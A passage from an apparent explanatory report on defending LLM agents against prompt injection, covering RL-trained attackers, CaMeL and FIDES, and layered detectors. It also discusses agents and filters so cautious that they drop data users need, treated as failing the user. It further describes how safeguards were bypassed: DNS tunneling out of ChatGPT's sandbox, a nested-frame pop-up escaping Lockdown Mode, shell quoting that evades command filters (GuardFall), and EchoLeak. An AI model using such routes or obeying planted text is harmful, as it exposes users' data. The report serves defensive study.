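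*Heads of Security* (2026) reports a test with a different attacker, RL-Hammer, which Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues introduced in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025). RL-Hammer trains a small open model to write planted text. When the attacker was trained against another model, its attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna at most 4% of the time on 100 goals held out from training. When it was trained against Luna itself, they succeeded 36% to 40% of the time.

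OpenAI had measured a rate of 2.94% for indirect attacks on Luna. The tasks differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the 36% to 40% rate shows that even after very expensive adversarial training, a small attacker can find weaknesses if it can practise on the target.

### When more successful attacks make worse training data

A red team that breaks more tasks seems likely to produce better training data. In November 2026, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues) tested this assumption by comparing RL-Hammer with a newer tool from *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026).

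With both tools, almost every early attempt against a well-defended model fails. If a few succeed, reinforcement learning makes the attacker repeat them and stop exploring before it finds anything better. RL-Hammer compensates for the shortage of successes by training on an easier model at the same time. PISmith encourages more varied text while successes are rare and gives each success extra weight.

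He and colleagues ran both tools on 560 training tasks. They then trained two small open models on the successful attacks, using either reinforcement learning or imitation, in which the model copies recorded examples of good behaviour. Finally, they attacked the trained models in 40 cases from AgentDojo, with one static attack and two adaptive ones not used in training. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best. The PIPETTE rows show results for the researchers' own tool, explained below.

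| Model | Source of training attacks | Training tasks broken | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | Hijacked after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 70.54% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
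| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 41.07% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith broke twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, yet after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the model was still hijacked in 19 of the 40 cases, compared with 11 after training on RL-Hammer's. PISmith also did worse in both comparisons on Llama and better in the other one on Qwen, but by only one or two cases each time. Even the gap of eight could be partly chance. The results cast doubt on the number of broken tasks as a measure of training data quality, but they don't establish that PISmith's attacks are worse for training in general.

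### Thousands of rewordings

He and colleagues suspected that the tools kept using the same few techniques. For example, an attacker might discover that the agent obeys planted text saying the user's task is already finished. The attacker can then collect rewards by making this claim in thousands of ways, but a model trained on these attacks mostly learns to resist that one claim.

RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding the attacker for text that differed from earlier attacks. It earned the reward by changing capitalization and wording or by adding irrelevant text, but kept using the same technique.

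PIPETTE's attacker earns an extra reward for new techniques instead. A language model reads each successful attack and explains how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A program then condenses the explanations into a dictionary of basic techniques. When a new attack arrives, the program finds the entries that best match it, and another language model rates how fully they explain it. The extra reward is

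*S* × (1 − *E*)

where *S* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and *E* is the rating, from 0 (unexplained) to 1 (fully explained). A working attack that the dictionary explains almost completely, with *E* = 0.9, earns 0.1. One that uses a mostly unfamiliar technique, with *E* = 0.2, earns 0.8. Because the program regularly adds new techniques to the dictionary, the attacker can't keep earning the reward with the same discovery.

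The researchers also used the ratings to test their suspicion, by building dictionaries from each tool's attacks and checking how well these explained a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the early stages. PIPETTE's score later reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. Its attacks also produced the most robust model in all four comparisons in the table.

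Variety is a plausible reason, but PIPETTE also broke the most tasks and collected the most attacks. On Qwen, it collected 8,299 attacks and PISmith collected 7,132, but that difference seems too small to explain why the hijacking rate fell from 47.5% to 20%. However, nobody has checked the language model's ratings against human judgements, and the researchers do not claim that a lack of variety is the only cause.

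*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a similar reward a few months earlier. During training, the success rate of held-out attacks fell from 50% to 20% with the reward and rose from 20% to 25% without it. The run with the reward started with a weaker defender, so the final difference of five points is a fairer measure of the reward's benefit than the thirty-point fall.

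### Agents that become too suspicious

An agent can avoid every instruction planted in an email by refusing to read email. Refusing is often the right response to a jailbreak, but in an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim and usually still needs the rest of the email. An office assistant that stops processing an invoice because the client wrote "please pay by Friday" has failed its user, even though nobody attacked it.

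Some of the low hijacking rates in the table came with worse performance on ordinary tasks. Llama completed 39 of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks before training, 15 after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, and 29 when trained with reinforcement learning instead.

One likely cause is that the standard reward gives a single score for the whole task. The agent gets 1 if it finishes the user's task without obeying the attacker, and 0 otherwise. An agent that obeys the planted email gets the same 0 as one that ignores it but gives up on the user's request, although the two agents need opposite corrections.

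PIPETTE's defensive training adds two things. The agent learns to check whether the data contains instructions, and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. It also gets feedback on each token it writes. During training, the developers know which text is planted, so they can calculate how likely each token would be if someone told the agent to ignore that text, and how likely if someone told it to obey. The feedback is based on

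log(probability if told to ignore ÷ probability if told to obey)

A token that starts a search for the user's invoice will tend to score above zero, while one that starts an email to the attacker will tend to score below zero, so the agent can learn which part of its response was wrong.

With this training, Llama completed 40 of the 97 ordinary tasks, and Qwen completed 63, up from 60 before training. These gains are too small to mean much, but the large loss no longer occurred.

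Filters can also be too cautious, which attack success rates alone don't show. When He and colleagues tested a filter called PromptGuard on Qwen with one type of static attack, only 0.24% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed just 16% of the users' tasks because the filter discarded every tool result it flagged, including the information the user needed. With PIPETTE, 1.43% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 58% of the tasks.

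### PIPETTE under adaptive attack

The researchers then tested the complete method on three models against two adaptive attacks, each with about 250 attempts per case. One was TAP, which Google had also used. The other was a genetic search, which keeps the most promising texts and makes new versions of them.

| Model | Training against injection | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 7.5% | 17.5% |
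| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None added | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI's original training | 50% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

The drop from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B is far too large to be due to chance, but the exact rates are less certain because each is based on only 40 cases. By the rule of three, even the 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. On Qwen3.6-27B, the protection also reduced the share of users' tasks completed under attack from 97.5% to between 87.5% and 90%.

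The attacks were also fairly weak by late 2026 standards. The model that wrote them had 4 billion parameters and was not told how PIPETTE works. A stronger attacker, like the best one in Google's swarm study, might well exceed 10%. The defended models had at most 27 billion parameters, and nobody appears to have published a test of PIPETTE on a leading commercial model.

PIPETTE also collects all its attacks from the model before defensive training, so it cannot discover weaknesses that the training introduces. He and colleagues leave further rounds to future work, noting that once the model resists nearly everything, a new attacker may have too few successes to learn from.

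## Which safeguards still work when the model is deceived?

Even the most robust models sometimes follow planted text, so a developer has to plan for successful injections. Suppose the office assistant reads a stranger's email and from then on outputs whatever tool calls the stranger wants. The stranger could try to steal company information, write to a colleague in the employee's name, or hide an urgent message from her (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*). Whether any of this works depends on what the application allows.

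### Taking privileges away

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. An assistant that summarises an employee's inbox needs to read email but not delete it, so the developer can leave out the delete tool. A planted email then cannot make the assistant delete anything. The assistant also needs narrower access than the employee's own login provides, because that login covers every file she can open, while her request may concern only one. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also distinguishes having a valid credential from being authorised to take a specific action.

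Least privilege helps less when the task itself requires dangerous access. An email assistant, for example, has to read messages from strangers, look things up and send replies.

The application can also remove privileges partway through a task, once the assistant has read text from a stranger, as David C recommends. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested a similar approach at Microsoft in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. After their agent read untrusted text, software blocked most of the tool calls that could do damage. None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary office tasks as before. Many useful requests involve reading outside text and then acting on it.

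### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simple test for these choices. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of the following properties:

- A. It processes untrusted input.
- B. It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C. It can change things or communicate with the outside.

The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta, because property C also includes changes such as deleting a folder. If a task needs all three properties, the agent needs supervision through human review or some other reliable check.

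Meta applies the rule to an email bot. Removing A means the bot reads only messages from trusted senders. Removing B means it runs somewhere with no private data. Removing C means it writes only to trusted recipients, or sends a message only after a person has checked the draft.

However, trusted senders can unknowingly pass on planted text, as the colleagues in Måløy's Word example did. An email bot without private data isn't much use. Removing C is probably best for the office assistant, though the assistant could still give the employee a false summary. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's answers.

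An agent may also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. In Meta's example, it first browses the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any planted text it read online is still in the prompt, so the agent could still delete an internal file unless the switch also removes its ability to delete files.

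### Asking the user to confirm

If the assistant has to ask before every consequential action, a careful employee will notice an email addressed to a stranger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this burden reasonable at a desktop computer, where she can read the draft, but much heavier when she talks to the assistant through a watch.

Requiring confirmation only for messages sent outside the company would still prevent leaks to outsiders, but a planted email could have the assistant ask a colleague to ignore a security alert. Even a careful reader can miss data that an attacker has hidden in the draft as non-printing characters. Costa and colleagues also warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start to approve them automatically.

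Asking the user to confirm an action works best when requests are rare and the user can judge what she sees. Few office workers could tell whether a long computer command is safe, so asking them to approve one mostly shifts the blame to them.

### Sandboxes and blocked exits

An agent that writes and runs code needs a sandbox to limit which files and servers the code can reach. A hijacked agent can then damage only what is inside the sandbox. But the agent still has to return results, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that it can leak information through the analysis or chart it produces.

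The sandbox may also have a way to send data out that its builders overlooked. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes one in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. it-daily's *ChatGPT sandbox bypassed via DNS tunneling* explains that OpenAI had largely blocked ordinary outgoing connections but still allowed DNS, the system that looks up the numeric address of a website. An attacker who owns a domain can see lookups for names within it, so stolen data can reach the attacker as part of a made-up name. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence of malicious use.

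Containment need not make an agent much less useful. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tested Argus, a monitor that works at the operating-system level. Argus usually stops only the offending process or connection, so the agent can detect the failure and try another way. Across four models, Argus reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 0.7 percentage points.

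### Designs that keep strangers' text away from decisions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with current models. They recommend building more limited agents, in which untrusted text the agent has read cannot trigger a consequential action, and describe six ways to do this.

| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
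| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, though a malicious request can still select a listed action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the inputs to those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
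| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Change the text that the second model produces |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which ordinary software runs | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect the answer through other text still in the prompt |

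Map-reduce is particularly good at limiting damage. If an employee asks for all of this month's invoices, a separate model instance checks each file and answers only yes or no. An instruction planted in a file can get that file counted as an invoice, but the attacker could have achieved the same by sending a fake invoice. The instruction can't affect the decision on any other file. The design doesn't work for requests such as "answer this client's questions", which need more than a yes or no.

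### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL, the design from Google and ETH Zurich, combines the dual model with a program and adds rules about where data may go. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts, which work together like this:

1. A privileged model reads the employee's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails or files. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
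2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables, and the privileged model does not see what is in them.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. A value made from other values inherits their restrictions.
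5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a function that looks at the tool, its inputs and their labels. The policy allows or denies the call.

Suppose the employee writes, "Find Bob's address in my email and send him the Q3 budget." In simplified form, the plan might be:

```
messages = search_email("Bob")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", messages)
budget = find_file("Q3 budget")
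send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

A stranger has sent the user an email that mentions Bob, so the search finds it. If the email contains an instruction to delete the finance folder, the folder is not deleted, because the privileged model never reads the instruction, the plan contains no delete call, and the quarantined model has no tools.

The stranger might instead try to trick the quarantined model into returning the stranger's address as Bob's. This could work, because the quarantined model is as easy to fool as any other. The plan would be unchanged, but its last line would send the budget to the stranger. But if the budget's label allows only the finance team to read it, a policy can deny any email that would send it to someone else.

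Bob gets his budget if he is on the finance team. If he is an outside accountant, the same policy blocks a legitimate request, because it checks whether he is on the list and not whether the employee trusts him. The developer then has to let the employee make an exception.

CaMeL checks each call just before it happens, when earlier steps may already have run. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore added a check of the whole plan before it starts. Their tool can enforce a rule such as "never disconnect a computer without approval" on every path through the program. It sometimes rejects safe plans because it also considers paths the program could never take.

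### What CaMeL guarantees

The main guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as keeping the agent's tool calls within a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Unlike a red-teaming result, this guarantee does not depend on how many attacks someone tried. A stranger cannot add a step to the plan by rewording the email, however many times they try.

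However, the plan may contain choices, and untrusted text can affect which option the program takes. If the employee asks the assistant to pay an invoice once the supplier confirms delivery, a false confirmation leads to a payment. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. It does not break the guarantee, because the employee's request included the payment, but she would still lose the money.

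CaMeL's protection against data theft also depends on its policies. Without one, it would have sent the budget to the stranger. Even a good policy can fail if a label is wrong, and the existing interpreter misses some indirect connections between values. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to false and changes it to true only if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, `urgent` may keep its trusted label even though its value depended on the email.

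CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its guarantee can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent coordinated two others, with CaMeL protecting each of the three. A user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. One agent fetched the details from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email them to an outside address. The coordinator put the resulting text into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan.

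The researchers had set no data policies, and a policy against sending applicants' details outside would presumably have stopped this email. But the stranger's text had changed an agent's plan, which CaMeL is supposed to make impossible. The researchers fixed the problem by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks any request whose instructions contain text from a tool.

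The test of both versions used AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents, with 949 attacked cases for each of five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the attacks were not very strong. The explanation of why the separate channels work is therefore better evidence for them than the 0% success rate.

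### FIDES and the value of a yes or no

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, also labels data, but its planning model chooses one tool call at a time and doesn't require a complete plan at the start. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores that text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes CaMeL and FIDES as two versions of the dual-model design.

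One label records whether data is trusted, and another records who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. FIDES can use these labels to require that consequential tool calls come from trusted information and that messages go only to people allowed to read everything in them.

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to check her last three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to her calendar. The planning model needs information from the emails before it can choose the next step. FIDES has a quarantined model answer yes or no and shows the planning model only that answer. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and time into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar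 tool.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

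On average, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent under the same rules and 84% for the unprotected one. Hiding data in variables therefore recovered some of the usefulness lost to the rules, but not most of it. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with rules doubled to 16 percentage points.

No attack broke the rules, but 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES without them, so the variables alone were not enough. The test favored FIDES in one respect, because the researchers marked as untrusted exactly the data that AgentDojo's attacks use. In practice, a company has to decide which data to distrust before it knows where an attack will come from.

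FIDES guarantees only that secret data does not flow directly to someone who shouldn't have it. Someone who can see the order of the agent's tool calls might still infer a little about that data. For example, if the agent contacts a lawyer only after finding a certain kind of email, the message to the lawyer reveals that such an email exists. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would rule out too many ordinary tasks.

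### The cost in usefulness

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces performance vary with the model and the task. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Most failures happened because the agent committed to a plan too early and the task turned out to need another step.

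Three other studies compared CaMeL with other defences. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) used newly generated attack cases, *CapLite* (2026) used small models, and *ActGuard* (2026) used AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks.

| Study | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| *The Devil is in the Context* | 2.5%, compared with 17.5% undefended | 27.5% |
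| *CapLite* | 20 of 13,935 | About 29% under attack |
| *ActGuard* | None | None under attack |

The last result is the least encouraging, since an agent that never finishes a task is safe but useless. CaMeL is poorly suited to open-ended tasks because the right next step often depends on what the agent has just read. Small models probably also struggle to write a correct program without seeing the data it will process.

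CaMeL is also slow. It took an average of 212 seconds per task in the *ActGuard* test, and *AttriGuard* (2026) measured 165 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash, at least ten times as long as without a defence. *CapLite* tested a lighter design of the same name, which completed as many tasks as CaMeL at less than a fifth of the cost and let no attacks through.

Filters often seem to offer a better trade-off between security and usefulness, but they tend to do worse once attackers adapt. In *The Devil is in the Context*, one filter let through 7.5% of attacks while the agent completed 90% of its tasks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an attacking model six rounds to improve each planted text, and attack success against a filter called PIGuard rose from 0% to 28% on GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four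 of the five models.

The loss of usefulness also depends on how people phrase their requests. Ma and colleagues found that attacks worked best when the user let outside text decide the action, as in "do all the tasks on this list". Against an unprotected GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time on such requests and between 43% and 64% of the time on more specific ones. A fixed plan also handles open-ended requests worst, so an employee who says exactly what she wants is more secure and loses less usefulness.

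CaMeL also seems to protect less well when an agent's main tool is a command line. In the Argus study, it stopped only 54.8% of attacks on an agent using GPT-5.1. *INFUSE* (2026) found no clear benefit from a version of CaMeL adapted to command-line agents, though its results do not cover every way of building CaMeL. A likely reason is that a plan protects the user by limiting which tools run, so it blocks very little when one permitted tool can run any command.

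### Lockdown Mode and the pop-up

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a much simpler safeguard. This free, optional ChatGPT setting closes channels through which data could leave, but does not try to stop injections. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for business customers on 13 February and for personal accounts on 4 June.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting that limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so ChatGPT can't send data out by requesting a live page. The setting also turns off Deep Research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis, and may stop it from showing images in answers. Memory, file uploads and conversation sharing still work, and network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does not change. In company accounts, administrators decide which connected apps remain available,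 and data could also leave through any of those apps.

OpenAI does not promise that Lockdown Mode prevents all data theft. Willison (2026) inferred from its launch that ChatGPT's default settings do not provide robust protection against a determined attacker. The criticism seems fair, since most users will never turn on a setting that removes so many features.

Check Point's researchers found a way around Lockdown Mode through an unrelated feature, which displays previews of web pages that ChatGPT has written. Because a page may contain code, its preview runs in a sandbox that blocks access to the user's account data and stops the page from contacting outside servers without permission.

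According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), ChatGPT intercepted the page's direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox's settings still allowed pop-ups and let them escape its restrictions. The researchers placed another frame, a page within the page, inside the preview. This frame had its own function for opening windows, which ChatGPT did not intercept. The resulting pop-up ran outside the sandbox, and Lockdown Mode no longer applied to it.

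An attacker could start this with a crafted prompt, a malicious custom version of ChatGPT or a shared chat. In the desktop app, the theft required no click. The pop-up could also show a fake update that tricked the user into installing malware.

OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and Check Point published the details in November. Check Point tested the fix and confirmed that it worked, according to *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026). A week before Check Point published, another company, Parameter Labs, had described a different flaw in the same preview feature. That flaw let an attacker take over an account if the user opened a shared chat and clicked once.

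### GuardFall

Coding agents often work through a shell, the program that runs typed commands. A hijacked agent could use the shell to delete files or install malware, so many developers add a filter that checks each command against a list of dangerous patterns. Such a filter is deterministic, but it can still misjudge a command.

Adversa AI, a security company, found that the filters check a command before the shell changes its text. The shell then removes quotation marks and replaces certain abbreviations with their full values, so a dangerous command can pass the filter in a form that looks harmless. An attacker could exploit this by planting instructions in the documentation of a software package that the agent reads. Adversa calls the flaw GuardFall, although security specialists have known about the underlying trick for decades.

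*GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Adversa found the flaw in ten of the eleven open-source agents it examined, including Cline, Goose and OpenHands. The exception was Continue. Ten separate projects are unlikely to have made the same mistake unless it was easy to make, and their developers may have trusted the filters more because they were ordinary code.

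### Why engineers can close these flaws completely

An application can avoid GuardFall by starting an approved program directly instead of through a shell, and passing its inputs separately, much as a parameterised query keeps values separate from the SQL. No shell then rewrites the text after the filter checks it, so the same attack fails even if the attacker controls every word the model outputs. Adding more patterns to the filter would not fix the flaw, because a shell offers many ways to write the same command.

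The pop-up flaw has a similar solution. The sandbox can refuse permission to open any window, whichever function the page calls. If OpenAI merely added the second function to those it intercepts, someone may find a third. In both cases an engineer can say exactly what the software should forbid, find where it fails to, and check the fix by reading the code.

Fixing one flaw completely leaves the others in place. Blocking pop-ups does not stop leaks through DNS lookups, and fixing both would not have stopped the leak in EchoLeak, where the data left through a Teams service. Each feature can add another way for data to leave, as the page preview did.

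### False answers need no exit

An assistant that leaks no data can still mislead its user. OpenAI warns that a file uploaded in Lockdown Mode may contain an instruction that makes ChatGPT answer incorrectly. CaMeL and FIDES have the same gap. If an employee asks the assistant to summarize her emails and send the summary to her manager, a planted instruction can make the quarantined model leave out a missed deadline. The assistant then uses the correct tool to send her manager the incomplete summary.

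The altered text can cause further harm when someone acts on it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a manipulated draft could contain instructions to the employee's coworkers, or another injection aimed at their assistants.

Costa and colleagues suggest a stricter rule that also requires the contents of a message to come from trusted sources. This would stop a stranger's email from distorting the summary, but it would also prevent the assistant from summarising a stranger's email for anyone else. A company might accept that limit for payment details but not for meeting notes.

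The application can handle important facts without the model. In the financial report from Måløy's example, ordinary software could copy the revenue figures from the company's accounts and let Copilot write only the text around them. A planted instruction could still make the commentary misleading, but it could not halve the reported revenue.

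## How much protection do several imperfect layers give together?

A fixed rule cannot stop a planted email from distorting a summary, and strict rules make an assistant less useful. Vendors therefore add safeguards that make the model less likely to follow planted text. In security engineering, defence in depth means combining safeguards so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. How well this works depends on how often each layer fails and whether the layers fail against the same attacks.

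### Ranking, marking and detecting

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt first, then the user's request, then anything a tool returns, such as an email. During training, the model sees conflicts between these sources and learns to follow the higher-ranked one. OpenAI trained GPT-4o-mini this way. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which fewer teams broke GPT-4o-mini than Phi-3, a Microsoft model. The ranking may explain this, though the two models differ in many other ways. The researchers later replayed contest attacks on GPT-5, supplying the emails as tool results so that the ranking would apply. The attacks still succeeded 22.8% of the time, compared with at most 0.2% on older benchmarks for agents.

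Spotlighting, a Microsoft technique, changes the prompt instead of the model. The application can put a random marker before and after the email, insert a special symbol between all its words, or convert the email into a simple code that the model can read, such as Base64. In each version, the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. The model may still follow them, so Spotlighting is a probabilistic defence. The marking can also confuse a weaker model. In the contest, almost no attacks worked on Phi-3 when Spotlighting marked a long series of emails, possibly because the model could no longer make sense of the emails.

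Detectors look for injections so that the application can block them. Microsoft trains its detector, Prompt Shields, on known attack techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. TaskTracker, also from Microsoft, examines the model's internal state before and after it reads an email, looking for signs that the model has taken on a new task. A developer can also ask another language model, called an LLM judge, whether an email contains an injection.

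### Where Microsoft adds fixed rules

Microsoft uses hardened system prompts and Spotlighting to prevent injections, and Prompt Shields to catch some of the rest. It then tries to stop injections that get past both from doing harm, and most of its fixed rules are for this last stage. A company can label confidential documents so that Copilot will not summarise them. Copilot also blocks some links and images that could carry data out. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

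Microsoft compares this to how it protects ordinary software. Programmers still make mistakes handling memory, so Windows includes protections that make those mistakes harder to exploit. Microsoft prefers deterministic safeguards where possible, but says nobody yet knows how to detect every injection deterministically.

### Independent and shared failures

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent. Of 1,000 attacks, the first layer misses 100, the second misses 10 of those, and the third misses one. The combined miss rate is

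0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three layers for the same reason, such as being in a language that none of the detectors learned. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so it looks just as good as before when tested alone. If *q* is the chance that a layer misses one of the other attacks, then

0.05 + 0.95 × *q* = 0.10

which gives a *q* of about 5.3%. If the layers fail independently on these other attacks, the share that gets past all three is

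0.05 + 0.95 × *q*³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

The shared weakness makes the combined miss rate 50 times higher. A fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce it only from 5.01% to 5.00%. A layer that caught half of the attacks in the unfamiliar language, and nothing else, would cut it to about 2.5%.

An attacker who discovers that the detectors cannot handle a certain language can also write every email in that language, and all of them will get through.

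A developer has to run all the layers on the same attacks to find out how many get past every layer. Testing each layer separately can't show this, because three layers that each miss 10% of attacks could together miss anything from 0%, if no attack defeats all three, to 10%, if they all miss the same attacks.

### Do real detectors miss the same attacks?

This comparison uses data from a contest in which 839 people tried to make a simulated assistant send an unauthorised message. They submitted 461,640 emails between December 2024 and April 2025. They knew which defences the assistant used and learned whether each attempt had evaded them. In the first phase, 25,323 different emails made the assistant call its email tool. Abdelnabi and colleagues then ran every detector on all of these emails.

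The text classifier, an early version of Prompt Shields, missed 39.6% of them. An older version of TaskTracker missed 23.9%, a newer one 11.9%, and the LLM judge 0.6%. The table compares the combined miss rates with the rates expected if the detectors failed independently.

| Detectors | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and older TaskTracker | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Both versions of TaskTracker | 2.8% | 7.3% |
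| Text classifier and both versions of TaskTracker | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| All of these and the LLM judge | 0.007% | 0.2% |

The text classifier and TaskTracker examine different things, and the number of attacks they both missed was only slightly higher than expected if their failures were independent. The two versions of TaskTracker work in the same way, and they both missed more than twice as many as expected. About 50 attacks got past all four detectors, compared with an expected two. Adding the other three detectors to the LLM judge still cut its miss rate by about two thirds, but it would have cut it by 99% if the failures had been independent.

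These figures come from replayed attacks, but layering also helped in the live contest, where attackers could adapt to each defence. In one task, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, the attacker had to steal a profit forecast from another email. Of the teams that tried, 60% succeeded against the text classifier, 53% against Spotlighting, 44% against TaskTracker, 32% against the LLM judge and 17% against all the defences combined. The organisers then strengthened the defences for a second phase, and nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini.

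Getting past one layer can also make it harder to get past another. The assistant called its email tool for 19% of the submissions that a detector flagged, but only 4% of those that passed. An instruction clear enough for the model to follow seems to be easier to detect. The difference probably overstates this effect, because some participants submitted harmless emails to test the detectors.

### EchoLeak passed three layers for three reasons

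EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the 2025 attack on Copilot, got past Microsoft's injection detector, its link filter and the browser's list of approved image sources. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

| Layer | Why it failed | What would have happened if it had worked |
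|---|---|---|
| Detector | The email addressed a human reader and never mentioned AI | Copilot's model would not have received this email, but the attackers could have reworded it |
| Link removal | The filter recognised only some ways of writing a link or image | The leak would have failed with or without a click |
| Content policy | An approved Microsoft service passed requests on to outside servers | The automatic leak would have failed, but a user could still have leaked data by clicking a link |

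The three failures had no common technical cause, so the calculation that assumes a shared weakness does not apply. Multiplying miss rates would also be misleading, because the attackers worked on each layer until they found a gap. When the content policy blocked their first images, Aim's researchers tried a SharePoint service, but that route worked only if the user accepted an invitation, so they kept looking and found the Teams service. Once attackers know about a gap, attacks through it succeed nearly every time, even if the layer misses few attacks on average.

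The number of layers also depends on the route an attack takes. The version of EchoLeak that needed a click had to pass only the detector and the link filter, so a customer who counted three layers would have overestimated the protection against it.

Microsoft's detector was perhaps the least surprising failure. Attackers can reword an injection in many ways, so a detector needs a lot of realistic training data, which Aim's researchers describe as scarce.

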